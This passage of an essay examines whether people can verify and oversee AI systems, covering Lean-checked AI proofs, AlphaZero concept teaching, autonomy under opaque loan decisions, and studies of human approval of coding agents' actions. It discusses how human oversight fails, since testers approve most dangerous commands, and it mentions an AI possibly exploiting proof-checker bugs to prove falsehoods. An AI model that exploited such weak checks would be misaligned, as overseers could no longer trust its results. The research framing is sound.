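People may be able to tell whether a system's results are right even if nobody understands the system. In 1977 the inventors of the RSA cipher published a 129-digit number and challenged readers to find its two prime factors. In 1994 about 600 volunteers using some 1,600 computers found them, one with 64 digits and the other with 65. Anyone can confirm the answer by long multiplication, which takes 64 × 65 = 4,160 single-digit products and then adding them up, without knowing how the volunteers found the primes or being good at finding primes themselves. For problems like this one, people can catch a more capable solver's mistakes even if they can't predict what it will do.

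Checking a long proof used to require an expert who could follow it. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, removes that requirement. In Lean, every step must follow by a fixed rule from earlier steps or from a few basic axioms. A small program called the kernel checks each step without using the meaning of the symbols. Writing a proof in this form used to be extremely laborious. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did it for the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours. According to Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, the cost has fallen by a factor of about 10,000.

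If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem as written in Lean follows from the axioms. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that people still have to check that it is the theorem they had in mind. A slip in a definition can make a deep statement trivially true, just as any claim about the whole numbers above 5 and below 3 is true because there are none. The kernel can also have bugs. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that past bugs allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and thinks that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses to prove something false, though he saw no sign of this. By 20 November 2026, mathematicians had retracted several AI results that came without a Lean certificate, but none that came with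 one.

People can now know that a theorem is true, and use it in other work, when nobody can say why it is true. By the definition of understanding used here, they don't understand the theorem, because they can't question it and have learned no method to try on the next problem.

### What people understood of the proofs of 2026

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, according to the equations that engineers use for aircraft and weather. OpenAI's agents proved that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on it. People understand in outline how this happens. As OpenAI describes it, a vortex spirals inward and stretches, shrinking and speeding up while its energy stays finite. The terms in the equations grow enormous but cancel almost exactly, leaving only a smooth force. Specialists already knew the general approach,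 because Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years building such solutions from an infinite cascade of well-behaved layers. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on their work.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, still doubt that OpenAI provided a solution. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which lets mathematicians grasp what makes the theorem true and use the idea elsewhere. The two used to come together because nobody could write an enormously complicated proof without first having the main ideas, but AI can produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede accept that the Lean version makes the result certain, but they call it an answer and not yet a solution, citing the Clay Mathematics Institute's remark that a proof should give "not only certitude, but also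 understanding". That seems a little strict, since the problem asked whether fluids can blow up in this way and mathematicians now know that they can. But it is hard to deny that understanding is missing, and it may have been more valuable than the answer.

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) had made that case on 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement. Engineers already simulate fluids well, and an answer either way would not have transformed weather models. The problem mattered mainly for what people would learn by solving it, and Tao feared that a mostly AI-generated solution would contaminate it as a source of further advances. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* quotes a similar complaint, which compares such solutions to having machines lift your weights at the gym.

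OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was harder to follow. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate answers is intractable. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, read the paper on the night of its release in October. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), published her comments in *The Mathocalypse*. She complained that the paper cited irrelevant work, left a great deal unclear and was impossible to read without AI help. She also said that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built by a strange recursive construction and unlike either of the codes she would have expected.

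The two complaints support step 2 to different degrees. Bad writing isn't a result of capability, and a better writer, human or machine, can fix it. The strange code is closer to what we would expect if step 2 were true, since a system that isn't limited to familiar ideas will sometimes find unfamiliar ones. But human mathematicians have also baffled their colleagues with new constructions, and Moshkovitz expected to learn a lot from this one. She was already using AI to do so. When she asked the Astra model what one component of the proof was for, it assembled an answer from claims scattered across the paper. The same capability that produced the difficult construction was also helping her understand it, though she had to judge the answer with her own expertise.

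Aaronson wrote that hardly anyone had yet understood any of the 372 results in that release. He was writing a day after it, which is far too soon to tell whether people can understand them. Some of the November results are more informative. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three of them by how well people had "digested" them:

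- Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, with heavy AI assistance, had written a human-readable proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up with no outside force.
- Alpöge and Buckmaster had a proof of the same for the Navier–Stokes equations. Its broad strategy was clear, but it still needed a good deal of work to become a proper, professionally written proof.
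- Alpöge had used an internal AI model to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a broader form of the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. This proof existed only in Lean.

The Riemann proof is 17.4 million lines long. A person reading a line a second for eight hours a day would need more than 600 days to finish it, and might still not find the idea in it. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, and thinks this will probably take years.

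These cases don't show that people understand harder results less, because the Riemann proof was also the newest, and people had put the most effort into writing up the Euler proof. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him, for an earlier Euler result, the most horrendous he had ever read. He and Alpöge had meant to write it up elegantly, but published early because word had reached OpenAI, and he apologised for one of the papers as "AI slop". Even so, when Buckmaster explained the key ideas by phone, Tao (2026) summarised the strategy in a paragraph. It adds small, rapidly varying corrections again and again, letting the slower parts of the flow amplify each one. Competition had a similar effect on Unique Games, where three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In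 on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). Weizenbaum blamed haste for much of the opacity of software in his day, and haste seems partly to blame here too.

The minimum spanning tree paper is the most encouraging case. The problem is to find the cheapest set of cables that connects every town on a map. Computer scientists wanted a method whose number of steps grows only in proportion to the size of the map. In the best earlier method that didn't rely on random choices, the number of steps grew very slightly faster, and for decades nobody could close the gap. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that closes it. In a statement quoted in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), they say that AI generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then carefully verified the argument before simplifying and clarifying it. People can't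 usually simplify an argument they don't understand, so in this case the humans came to understand the AI's ideas.

Pace is still a problem. Suppose each of the 372 results in the October release took three specialists a month to understand. That would be 93 years of expert work for a single day's announcements, and other results followed within weeks. Even if people could understand every proof, the share they had understood could keep falling. This is Wiener's argument about time again, and it supports step 2 better than the idea that AI proofs are beyond human comprehension, which has little evidence behind it so far.

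### An older computer proof

Mathematicians had a milder version of this experience in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. They showed that every map must contain at least one arrangement of countries from a list of more than 1,800. They then used a computer for over a thousand hours to show that none of these arrangements could appear in a smallest map that needed a fifth colour, so no map needs one.

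Some mathematicians disliked the proof because nobody could check all the cases by hand. The geometer William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the controversy reflected a wish for human understanding of the proof and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. Later work settled whether the proof was correct but did not fully provide that understanding. In 1997 a second team cut the list to 633 arrangements but still needed a computer, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof checker could verify.

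In the 1976 four-colour proof, though, people devised the strategy and left only the cases to the machine. Anyone can learn in an afternoon why the argument works, apart from the details. Mathematicians at first had every detail of the Riemann proof but understood almost none of its strategy. That is a much larger loss of understanding, though perhaps a more temporary one, because the 17.4 million lines may contain a strategy, while the four-colour cases may have no deeper reason behind them.

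### Teaching a machine's ideas to grandmasters

Chess provides some direct evidence on whether people can learn what a stronger system has worked out. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human games, and it plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero used and people didn't.

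They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal values, like the three directions in the example of the loan applicant. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with lines that it had considered and rejected. They then searched for a direction v with

minimum ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at each step,

where z⁺ is the network's internal state along the chosen line and z⁻ its state along a rejected one. The constraint picks out something that the chosen plan has more of. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the sizes of v's entries, sets most of them to zero and so keeps the concept simple.

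Schut and colleagues then discarded most of the candidates. A direction had to be new, meaning that it carried information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. It also had to be teachable, meaning that it helped another AI agent that lacked the concept to choose good moves. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters. The players attempted some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves and then attempted others based on the same concepts. In one position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue the attack on the kingside. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board.

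All four grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its play than before, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans. This evidence is modest, because there were only four players and some of the improvement may have come from practice. A more important limitation is that Schut and colleagues had removed the concepts that another AI agent couldn't learn, so they could show that people can learn some of what AlphaZero knows, but not how much they can't learn. The grandmasters were also among the best chess players in the world, whereas the bank's clerk isn't an expert in credit risk and the applicant is even less likely to be one.

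Still, the study counts against a strong form of step 2. AlphaZero has the opacity of a trained network and is far better than people at its task, yet people could extract and learn some of its ideas.

### Decisions that nobody can check

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because the truth is much easier to establish there than at the frontiers of science or medicine. It can also be much harder to establish in lending. Suppose the bank's system approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of them default. The bank knows that 5 per cent of its loans went bad, but not how many of the 300 people it rejected would have repaid. If 100 of them would have, the default rate would still be 5 per cent. Later repayments won't reveal the mistake, because those 100 people never received a loan.

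Clinical trials can show that patients do better on average when doctors follow an AI system's advice, but not whether the advice was right for a particular patient, because that patient receives one treatment and never finds out how the other would have gone. A government that adopts an AI-designed tax reform has only one economy to try it on, and its citizens will disagree about what counts as success.

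Formal checking can cover part of such decisions. Cook suggests using it to verify that a set of security policies is consistent and achieves its purpose under stated assumptions, or that an automated contract limits someone's liability. The bank could prove that its software never approves a loan above a set size, but not that this applicant would have defaulted, or that avoiding defaults is the right aim for a bank in a poor town. The difference between a formal statement and what people mean is a nuisance in mathematics, but in lending the formal statement would leave out most of what the bank and the applicant would argue about.

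Societies have ways of settling facts that no machine can check. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) mentions the courts and science, which have authority on disputed facts but are expensive, slow and fallible. Both rely on people examining reasons and evidence, and an opaque decision gives them less to examine. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* adds that an answer is fragile if nobody can survey the steps that led to it, and that checking gets more expensive as people understand a field less well. The proof checker Lean has reduced this problem for theorems, but there is no equivalent for a diagnosis.

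People trust each other without seeing inside each other's heads, and Warwick Business School's *How can you trust AI* argues similarly that practical trust may depend on whether a system behaves coherently, responds to challenges and corrects itself. That is probably right for many uses. A nurse who has worked with a diagnostic system for years may have learned when to doubt it by finding out when it had been wrong. But the bank's clerk never finds out which refusals were mistakes, and can judge one only by following the reasons for it.

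## Why would losing control or understanding reduce autonomy?

According to step 3 of the autonomy argument, the clerk and the applicant are less autonomous because they can neither control the scoring system nor understand its refusals. Whether that is true depends on what they would have used the control or understanding for. Airline passengers lose no autonomy by not understanding or controlling the engines, because none of their plans depends on how the engines work. The applicant, however, has to decide what to do next year, and can't decide well without knowing why the application was refused. Step 3 is most plausible as the limited claim that people need to know what important decisions about them depend on and have some way to act on that knowledge, but seldom need to understand the machine.

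### What autonomy consists of

Philosophers usually set two conditions for autonomy, competence and authenticity. Competence is the ability to judge and choose well, which *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) takes to include memory, imagination, planning and self-control. Authenticity means that the values behind a choice are the person's own. This is harder to test because everyone gets their values from somewhere. *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes a test from the philosopher John Christman, under which a value is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting at length on it and on how they came to hold it. Someone who wants a delivery business because their mother ran one would probably pass, but someone who discovered that a year of targeted online adverts from a van dealer had led them to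 want one might not.

By these two conditions, the refused applicant has lost little autonomy. They can reason as well as before and still want the business for their own reasons, but they lack the van. Christman's account concerns a person's psychology, and Rubel and colleagues point out that even a hostage keeps the capacity for autonomy.

The philosopher Marina Oshana thinks that autonomy is actual command of one's life. She imagines a woman, the "angel of the house", who has chosen a subservient marriage, has thought about the choice and finds the life gratifying. This woman has no say in the family's finances and lacks the skills she would need to leave. She is competent and her values are her own, but Oshana denies that she is autonomous because somebody else runs her life. Oshana does consider a second woman autonomous, who is successful and independent but unhappy with her way of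 life and wishes she lived like the first.

Rubel and colleagues don't choose between Christman and Oshana, since the two would usually agree on who has been wronged. That is reasonable for their purposes, but the difference matters for step 3. Anyone who loses control over an important part of their life has less command of it, almost by definition. When a loss of understanding reduces autonomy, it usually does so by reducing competence, so anyone who makes this claim has to say what the person can no longer judge or plan.

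In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, Prunkl (2022) sorts the possible harms from AI into two groups. The harms to authenticity are manipulation, deception, and adaptive preferences (coming to want only what is on offer). The harms to agency, the ability to act on one's values with meaningful options to choose from, are lost opportunities, lost freedoms, lost competence to make decisions, and paternalism (overriding people's wishes for their own good). The refused loan is a lost opportunity, but it would be one even if a human officer had refused it with a full explanation, so the lost opportunity can't by itself be what is wrong with opacity.

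### Lost opportunities

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, explains what opacity adds to the harm. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system is opaque to someone to the extent that they can't grasp what caused its outputs.
2. People predict and influence an outcome by knowing its causes.
3. To live by their own plans, people must be able to predict and influence decisions that change their lives.
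4. Autonomy includes the ability to live by one's own plans.
5. So opaque systems that make life-changing decisions undermine the autonomy of the people they decide about.

A cause here is anything that would change the result, or its probability, if it alone changed. Suppose the applicant could pay off a credit card, build up another year of accounts or find a guarantor. Each would take a year, and only one would satisfy the scoring system. An applicant who knew which one would have the van in a year, while someone who had to try them in random order would wait one, two or three years with equal probability, or two years on average, and might well give up after the first. They also couldn't weigh the loan against other things they wanted, because they wouldn't know what getting it would take.

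Vaassen imagines GOV-1, a system that selects candidates for all government jobs. It chooses at least as well as any team of people or other program. Rejected candidates can have another system reconsider their applications, the government answers for any mistakes, and the public trusts the system. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire, so a student who wants a government job can't tell whether to work for higher grades or spend a year abroad. The example shows that not knowing how a system decides can make it harder to plan, even without error or bias. This argument is persuasive for decisions that people spend years preparing for, such as hiring and lending, but less so for emergency medicine, where hardly anyone prepares to qualify for treatment.

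Under this argument, an applicant who is refused a loan needs to know only the main factors that would reliably have changed the result. A list of the network's units that were active during the decision would be accurate but wouldn't help them. Vaassen thinks people could often find the main factors by comparing inputs with outputs, without looking inside the system. Knowing about a factor the applicant can't change, such as their age, gives them no control over the result, but it does give them a reason to try another lender.

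The bank has a reason to keep its criteria secret, because publishing them could attract applicants who had learned to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. That may sometimes justify secrecy, but the applicant still loses autonomy. Vaassen adds that people are less responsible for results they had no reliable way to influence. A bank that hides its criteria therefore can't fairly tell refused applicants that they should have managed their affairs better.

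### Terms that people could endorse

Even an applicant who knew all the criteria might object to them. Rubel and colleagues offer a test for such objections elsewhere in the same book. They start from the premise that people can form their own sense of what matters and can live by fair terms if others do too. Respecting those capacities, they argue, means treating people only in ways allowed by principles that each of them could reasonably endorse. So an institution wrongs people when it subjects them to a decision system that they couldn't reasonably endorse.

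Whether people could endorse a system depends on how reliable it is, whether it judges them on things they are responsible for, how much is at stake, and whether it puts extra burdens on some groups. One case in the book is IMPACT, a system for rating teachers in Washington, DC. In 2010 the city fired teachers whose scores fell in roughly the bottom 2 per cent, and in 2011 it raised the cut-off to about 5 per cent. Pupils' test results made up a large part of many teachers' scores, and those results reflect poverty and illness as well as teaching. A teacher could accept being fired for bad teaching as fair, but not being fired for low scores caused by pupils' poverty or illness.

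The applicant could accept that missed payments count against them, but could reasonably object if their postcode did, especially with their livelihood at stake. The objection might hold even if the system worked exactly as the bank intended. Susienka (2026) observes in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that a bank may care more about avoiding risky borrowers than about judging everyone accurately, and may accept turning away some safe ones.

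Opacity matters only indirectly here. A simple published formula that took thirty points off applicants from poor districts would fail the test. An opaque system might pass it, although applicants would have trouble finding out that it had. The argument therefore supports giving people a say over the terms more than it supports helping them understand the system. It also concerns respect for autonomy, which an institution can fail to show without reducing anyone's autonomy, so it bears on step 3 less directly than Vaassen's argument does.

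The book also argues for a claim to information, using a case much like the loan case. In 2015 an accident left Mikhail Arroyo unable to speak, walk or care for himself. His mother Carmen wanted him to live with her, and the manager of her apartment complex ran a background check using a product named CrimSAFE. The report listed a disqualifying criminal record but gave no date, charge or outcome, and the manager turned him down. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime. Neither the manager nor his mother could contest the finding, because neither knew what it was based on. On this view, Carmen had a claim to the facts even if she could no longer act on them, because people need such facts to make sense of their own lives. This demand is broader than Vaassen's and harder to limit, though the claim is strongest when a lot is at stake and can give way to other interests.

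### Lost competence

A loan clerk who relies on an AI system may lose the ability to judge loans. Buijsman and colleagues argue that using a tool competently includes knowing when to rely on it and when to stop and question it. To know this, people need signs that the tool is failing. Someone digging can see and feel that a shovel is broken. Radiologists learn to notice when a patient breathes during a scan, which blurs the image, and pilots memorise what to do when a warning light comes on. AI systems usually give no such sign, and some wrong outputs come with high confidence ratings. A professional who relies on such a system can't tell which decisions serve their own aims, and so is less competent and less autonomous in that part of their work.

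Suppose an applicant earns nearly all their income in the summer, and the scoring system's training data contained few such people. The clerk sees a score of 412 and has no reason to trust it less than another applicant's 412. A clerk who knew the case was unusual could ask for last summer's bank statements.

The argument is convincing about competence, but it leaves out authority. A clerk hired to apply a bank's rules never had much freedom to lend by their own values. Doctors and judges have more freedom to lose, and a warning may not be enough to protect it. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, a system that estimates whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted. It uses the patient's whole history of buying medicines, which can include painkillers for a pet. A doctor may know that the painkillers were for a pet and still have very little control, because doctors who prescribe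 more than the system advises may be labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licences.

### Values that change unnoticed

An AI system may also change what the clerk wants. Buijsman and colleagues suggest that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if they can become aware of it, since otherwise they can't ask whether it fits who they are. They argue that repeated use of AI can shift people's values without their noticing. In one experiment they cite, people wrote about social media with help from a language model biased for or against it. Their opinions tended to move towards the model's bias. Only 10 per cent of those who already agreed with the bias detected it, and only 30 per cent of those who disagreed.

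After five years of working with the scores, the clerk may have come to think of a good borrower as someone with a monthly salary, without ever deciding to. The applicant's values could change too, and after several unexplained refusals they may conclude that they never really wanted a business. People can also give up after an explained refusal, but they at least know something they could change instead of their goal.

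This is the weakest of the arguments. People absorb values from parents, bosses and newspapers without noticing, and we don't usually conclude that those values aren't their own. The clerk could also become aware of the change later, perhaps by rereading old files, so a change the clerk overlooked could still pass the test. The argument does show that people can lose autonomy while feeling entirely in charge, so users' reports that they feel in control are rather weak evidence that they are.

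### Public decisions

Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, is concerned with citizens. By algocracy he means a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and limit how people can take part in them. He separates two worries. One is that governments collect and use personal data in secret, which is a matter of privacy. The other is that nobody can follow the reasoning, which would remain a problem even if everyone had consented to the use of their data. His argument about the reasoning has two premises:

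1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and comprehend it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far people can do either.

So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions. Danaher illustrates premise 2 with an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is free shelf space. The system wastes less than the old arrangement by product type, but workers can find things only by following the algorithm's route. They know what the system is for and why it is efficient, but they can't manage without it. Danaher thinks such general knowledge isn't enough in politics. If a program picks out likely tax evaders, citizens must be able to examine the factors it uses, though not every detail of the code, as well as know what it does.

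This harm doesn't clearly fit Prunkl's list, because citizens suffer it together. The argument also doesn't apply directly to the refused loan, since a private bank has no political authority and the applicant can go to another bank. It would apply to a state lender, and perhaps to a scoring system that every bank shared.

Premise 1 looks too strong. Few citizens can follow how a central bank sets interest rates, but most accept its right to do so. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, argues that opacity destroys legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. That seems right for a program that chooses whom to audit, provided that people can contest the audit. It is less convincing for prison sentences, because a state that imprisons people owes them its reasons. A more modest version of Danaher's argument is still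 defensible, in which citizens, or officials who answer to them, must be able to examine and change the criteria.

### Choosing to hand over decisions

People often give up control deliberately, and doing so may be an exercise of autonomy. In *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*, Prunkl gives the example of Sarah, who is busy and asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and choose whatever he wants. Sarah has lost no autonomy, because she asked voluntarily and knew what she was asking for. Prunkl concludes that there is no inherent trade-off between human autonomy and machine independence. Dependence alone isn't the problem either, since people already depend on electricity and each other.

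This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people lose some autonomy with every task they give to a machine. But the bank, not the applicant, delegated the loan decision, and Prunkl counts automated loan decisions among the cases in which independent systems can undermine autonomy. Prunkl also discusses "decide-to-delegate", a proposal to let people choose which decisions to give to AI and take them back if necessary. As Prunkl notes, the proposal doesn't make clear who would choose, and the bank, its clerks and its applicants would probably choose differently.

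Even when people choose to delegate, the conditions for doing so autonomously are hard to meet. A professional who gets no sign when a system fails doesn't really know what they are delegating to. Someone who has lost the relevant skill may have the right to take a decision back but can't usefully do so. If a person gladly hands over all their financial decisions for life, Christman could still regard them as autonomous, while Oshana would not. Christman's answer seems better if the person can easily change their mind, and Oshana's seems better if they can't.

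### Losing a skill to gain something better

Mental arithmetic declined when people got calculators, but few of them feel less free. Buijsman and colleagues also accept that a programmer who becomes less able to write code alone may have lost nothing important, if the programmer and the AI together write better code than the programmer did before. People often give up some autonomy in a small task to gain more in pursuing a larger aim.

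A defender of step 3 can reply that losing a skill matters when people need that skill to tell whether the machine is serving their aims. A programmer can run a program and see whether it does what the customer wanted, even without being able to write it. The clerk can't test a refusal this way, so a clerk who can no longer judge an application has lost the only way to check the decision. A programmer who could no longer tell what the customer wanted would be in the same position. The defender is then claiming only that people need to keep the skills they use to judge results and set aims, which is narrower than the general complaint about deskilling (the loss of abilities to machines).

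### Opaque people

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold AI to a standard that no human could meet. Judges and loan officers can give reasons for their decisions, but those reasons may not describe how they actually decided, because people often misjudge their own motives and make up a plausible account afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who thinks that a well-groomed applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than a dishevelled one. According to Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, Andrea Bonezzi and other psychologists suggest that unreliable human explanations seldom bother anyone because people wrongly believe they understand how others decide.

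Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the double standard objection, reducing it to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparent AI. The second premise is doubtful, because AI and humans could both be too opaque. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and argue that a higher standard for algorithms is sometimes justified.

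Vaassen doesn't need a double standard, because his argument applies equally to people. If a loan officer refuses an applicant because of their shoes but says the reason was thin accounts, the applicant will waste a year on the accounts. This reply saves the argument but turns it into a general case for explaining important decisions, whoever makes them. Step 5 then needs a further reason for building AI around people. One such reason may be how widely a single AI system can be used. An applicant who can't understand one loan officer's decisions can try another bank, but that won't help if all the banks use the same inscrutable system.

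### When AI widens people's options

AI might also increase autonomy. The bank's system approved 700 of 1,000 applicants. Suppose its human officers would have approved only 600, with no fewer defaults. Then 100 more people have the van or shop they wanted and, in Oshana's sense, more command of their lives. Software may also be fairer. Danaher discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities by limiting human discretion, and that privileged people may dislike it because human officials are biased in their favour. Danaher doesn't endorse this, since designers can build their own biases into a system, but he thinks careful designers may be able to reduce bias.

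These benefits are gains in autonomy, so the defender can't dismiss them as mere efficiency. If the human officers gave honest reasons and the system gives none, the bank has to choose between 400 refusals with reasons and 300 without, and no theory of autonomy provides a way to weigh one against the other. Most of the 300 would probably prefer the system if they didn't know in advance who would get a loan. The defender's best answer is that the bank may not have to choose. GOV-1 would pick candidates just as well if it disclosed its criteria to them, unless they used the information to game it. The defender can still claim that opacity reduces autonomy even when the system is accurate and fair, but a large enough benefit can outweigh this loss.

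Susienka would still object to some accurate decisions. Susienka argues that a person being sentenced to life in prison deserves to have that decision made by someone who appreciates what it means for them. This is an argument from dignity, and someone could accept it while believing that autonomy is not at stake.

### Autonomy that people share

The losses so far have mostly fallen on one applicant or one clerk. Many philosophers think autonomy is also relational, meaning people can have it only under suitable social conditions. Oshana makes those conditions part of autonomy itself, including not being exposed to the arbitrary power of others. Rubel and colleagues illustrate this with the New York police, who stopped people in the street more than 4.4 million times between 2004 and 2012. About 52 per cent of those stopped were Black, in a city that was 23 per cent Black, and 98.5 per cent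 of the searches for weapons found none. A single stop might take only a few minutes. But people who could expect to be stopped at any time, often without good reason, had less control over their lives even on days when nobody stopped them.

A shared scoring system could have a similar but milder effect. People who had never applied for a loan might put off changing jobs or moving house in case it lowered their scores. Explaining each refusal would help people plan, but they would also learn to fit their lives more closely to the system's criteria. To change the criteria, they would have to act together through a regulator, a legislature or a borrowers' association.

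## What do studies show about people who decide with AI?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, about the people who supervise automatic systems. The paper's central irony, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, is that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness fade, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most. At the bank, a clerk who handles only the one application a month that the system can't settle gets almost no practice compared with a clerk who decides 20 a day, and that one application is probably harder than average.

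Recent studies support part of the autonomy argument. People who approve an AI system's actions one by one miss most of the dangerous ones, and people who take answers from AI learn less than those who work them out themselves. There is much less evidence that experts permanently lose skills they already had.

### From one suggestion to automatic approval

Suppose the bank's AI agent now asks a clerk to approve each payment. The clerk sees the agent's recommendation before opening the applicant's accounts, and is more likely to agree with it than if they had formed a view first. Psychologists call this anchoring. If the accounts then seem to contradict the recommendation, the clerk may still follow it. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

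The agent is usually right, so the clerk's checks seldom find anything. If one request in 200 is harmful and each takes 30 seconds to read, the clerk reads for 100 minutes to find one bad payment. Most people would start to skim what they approve, an effect called approval fatigue. A clerk who skims soon loses track of what the agent has done and why, which researchers call a loss of situation awareness. Someone who hasn't followed the earlier payments is less likely to notice an odd one, so the clerk has even less to go on besides the agent's recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues cite separate studies for these effects, so the sequence is a plausible reconstruction that researchers haven't observed from start to finish.

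Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some of the most direct evidence on how people approve an AI's actions. Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

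The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome the result, since it was about to make the automated check the default. Fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved the dangerous command, because about five in six did so even early in a session. They may never have been reading closely, or may not have recognised the danger.

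With figures like these, the machine in the off-switch game has less reason to wait. In the game's first example, waiting for a person with perfect judgement was worth 4 more than acting at once. If the person allows every good action but catches only 13.6 per cent of the bad ones, the advantage falls to 0.2 × 20 × 0.136, or about 0.5.

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. This may not be careless, since most of the commands are presumably safe. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, and users can compare that with what they wanted. To judge a command, they have to work out the consequences of a line of code. People seem to oversee AI better when they understand what they are judging.

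That works only if the agent follows its plan. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studies how developers supervise coding agents. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers in the study treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Developers who carefully review the code an AI agent writes are not much more likely to check its actions closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent also said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67 per cent said they did so, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reviewing the code is no substitute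 for checking actions, because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

Some of this may be sensible, since developers were most relaxed about letting agents use the internet or connected tools and least relaxed about letting them read secrets. But developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were no more careful. Of these, 70 per cent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't heard of one. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how long and how often people had used agents. The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits, so it can't show what caused the difference.

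Half of the respondents both said that agents had reduced their workload and rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. These developers have something like the partnership that Licklider proposed, in which the human judges the results, and many of them find that work exhausting.

### Do experts lose skills they already had?

Some of the best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks through a camera for growths in the bowel. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied how 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without such a system after they had begun using one. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

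The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But this was an observational study, and nobody assigned the doctors at random to work with or without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the patients, the season or other conditions could have changed at the same time. The study was also the only direct evidence of deskilling that the review's search found.

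A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, done before they had the AI system, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

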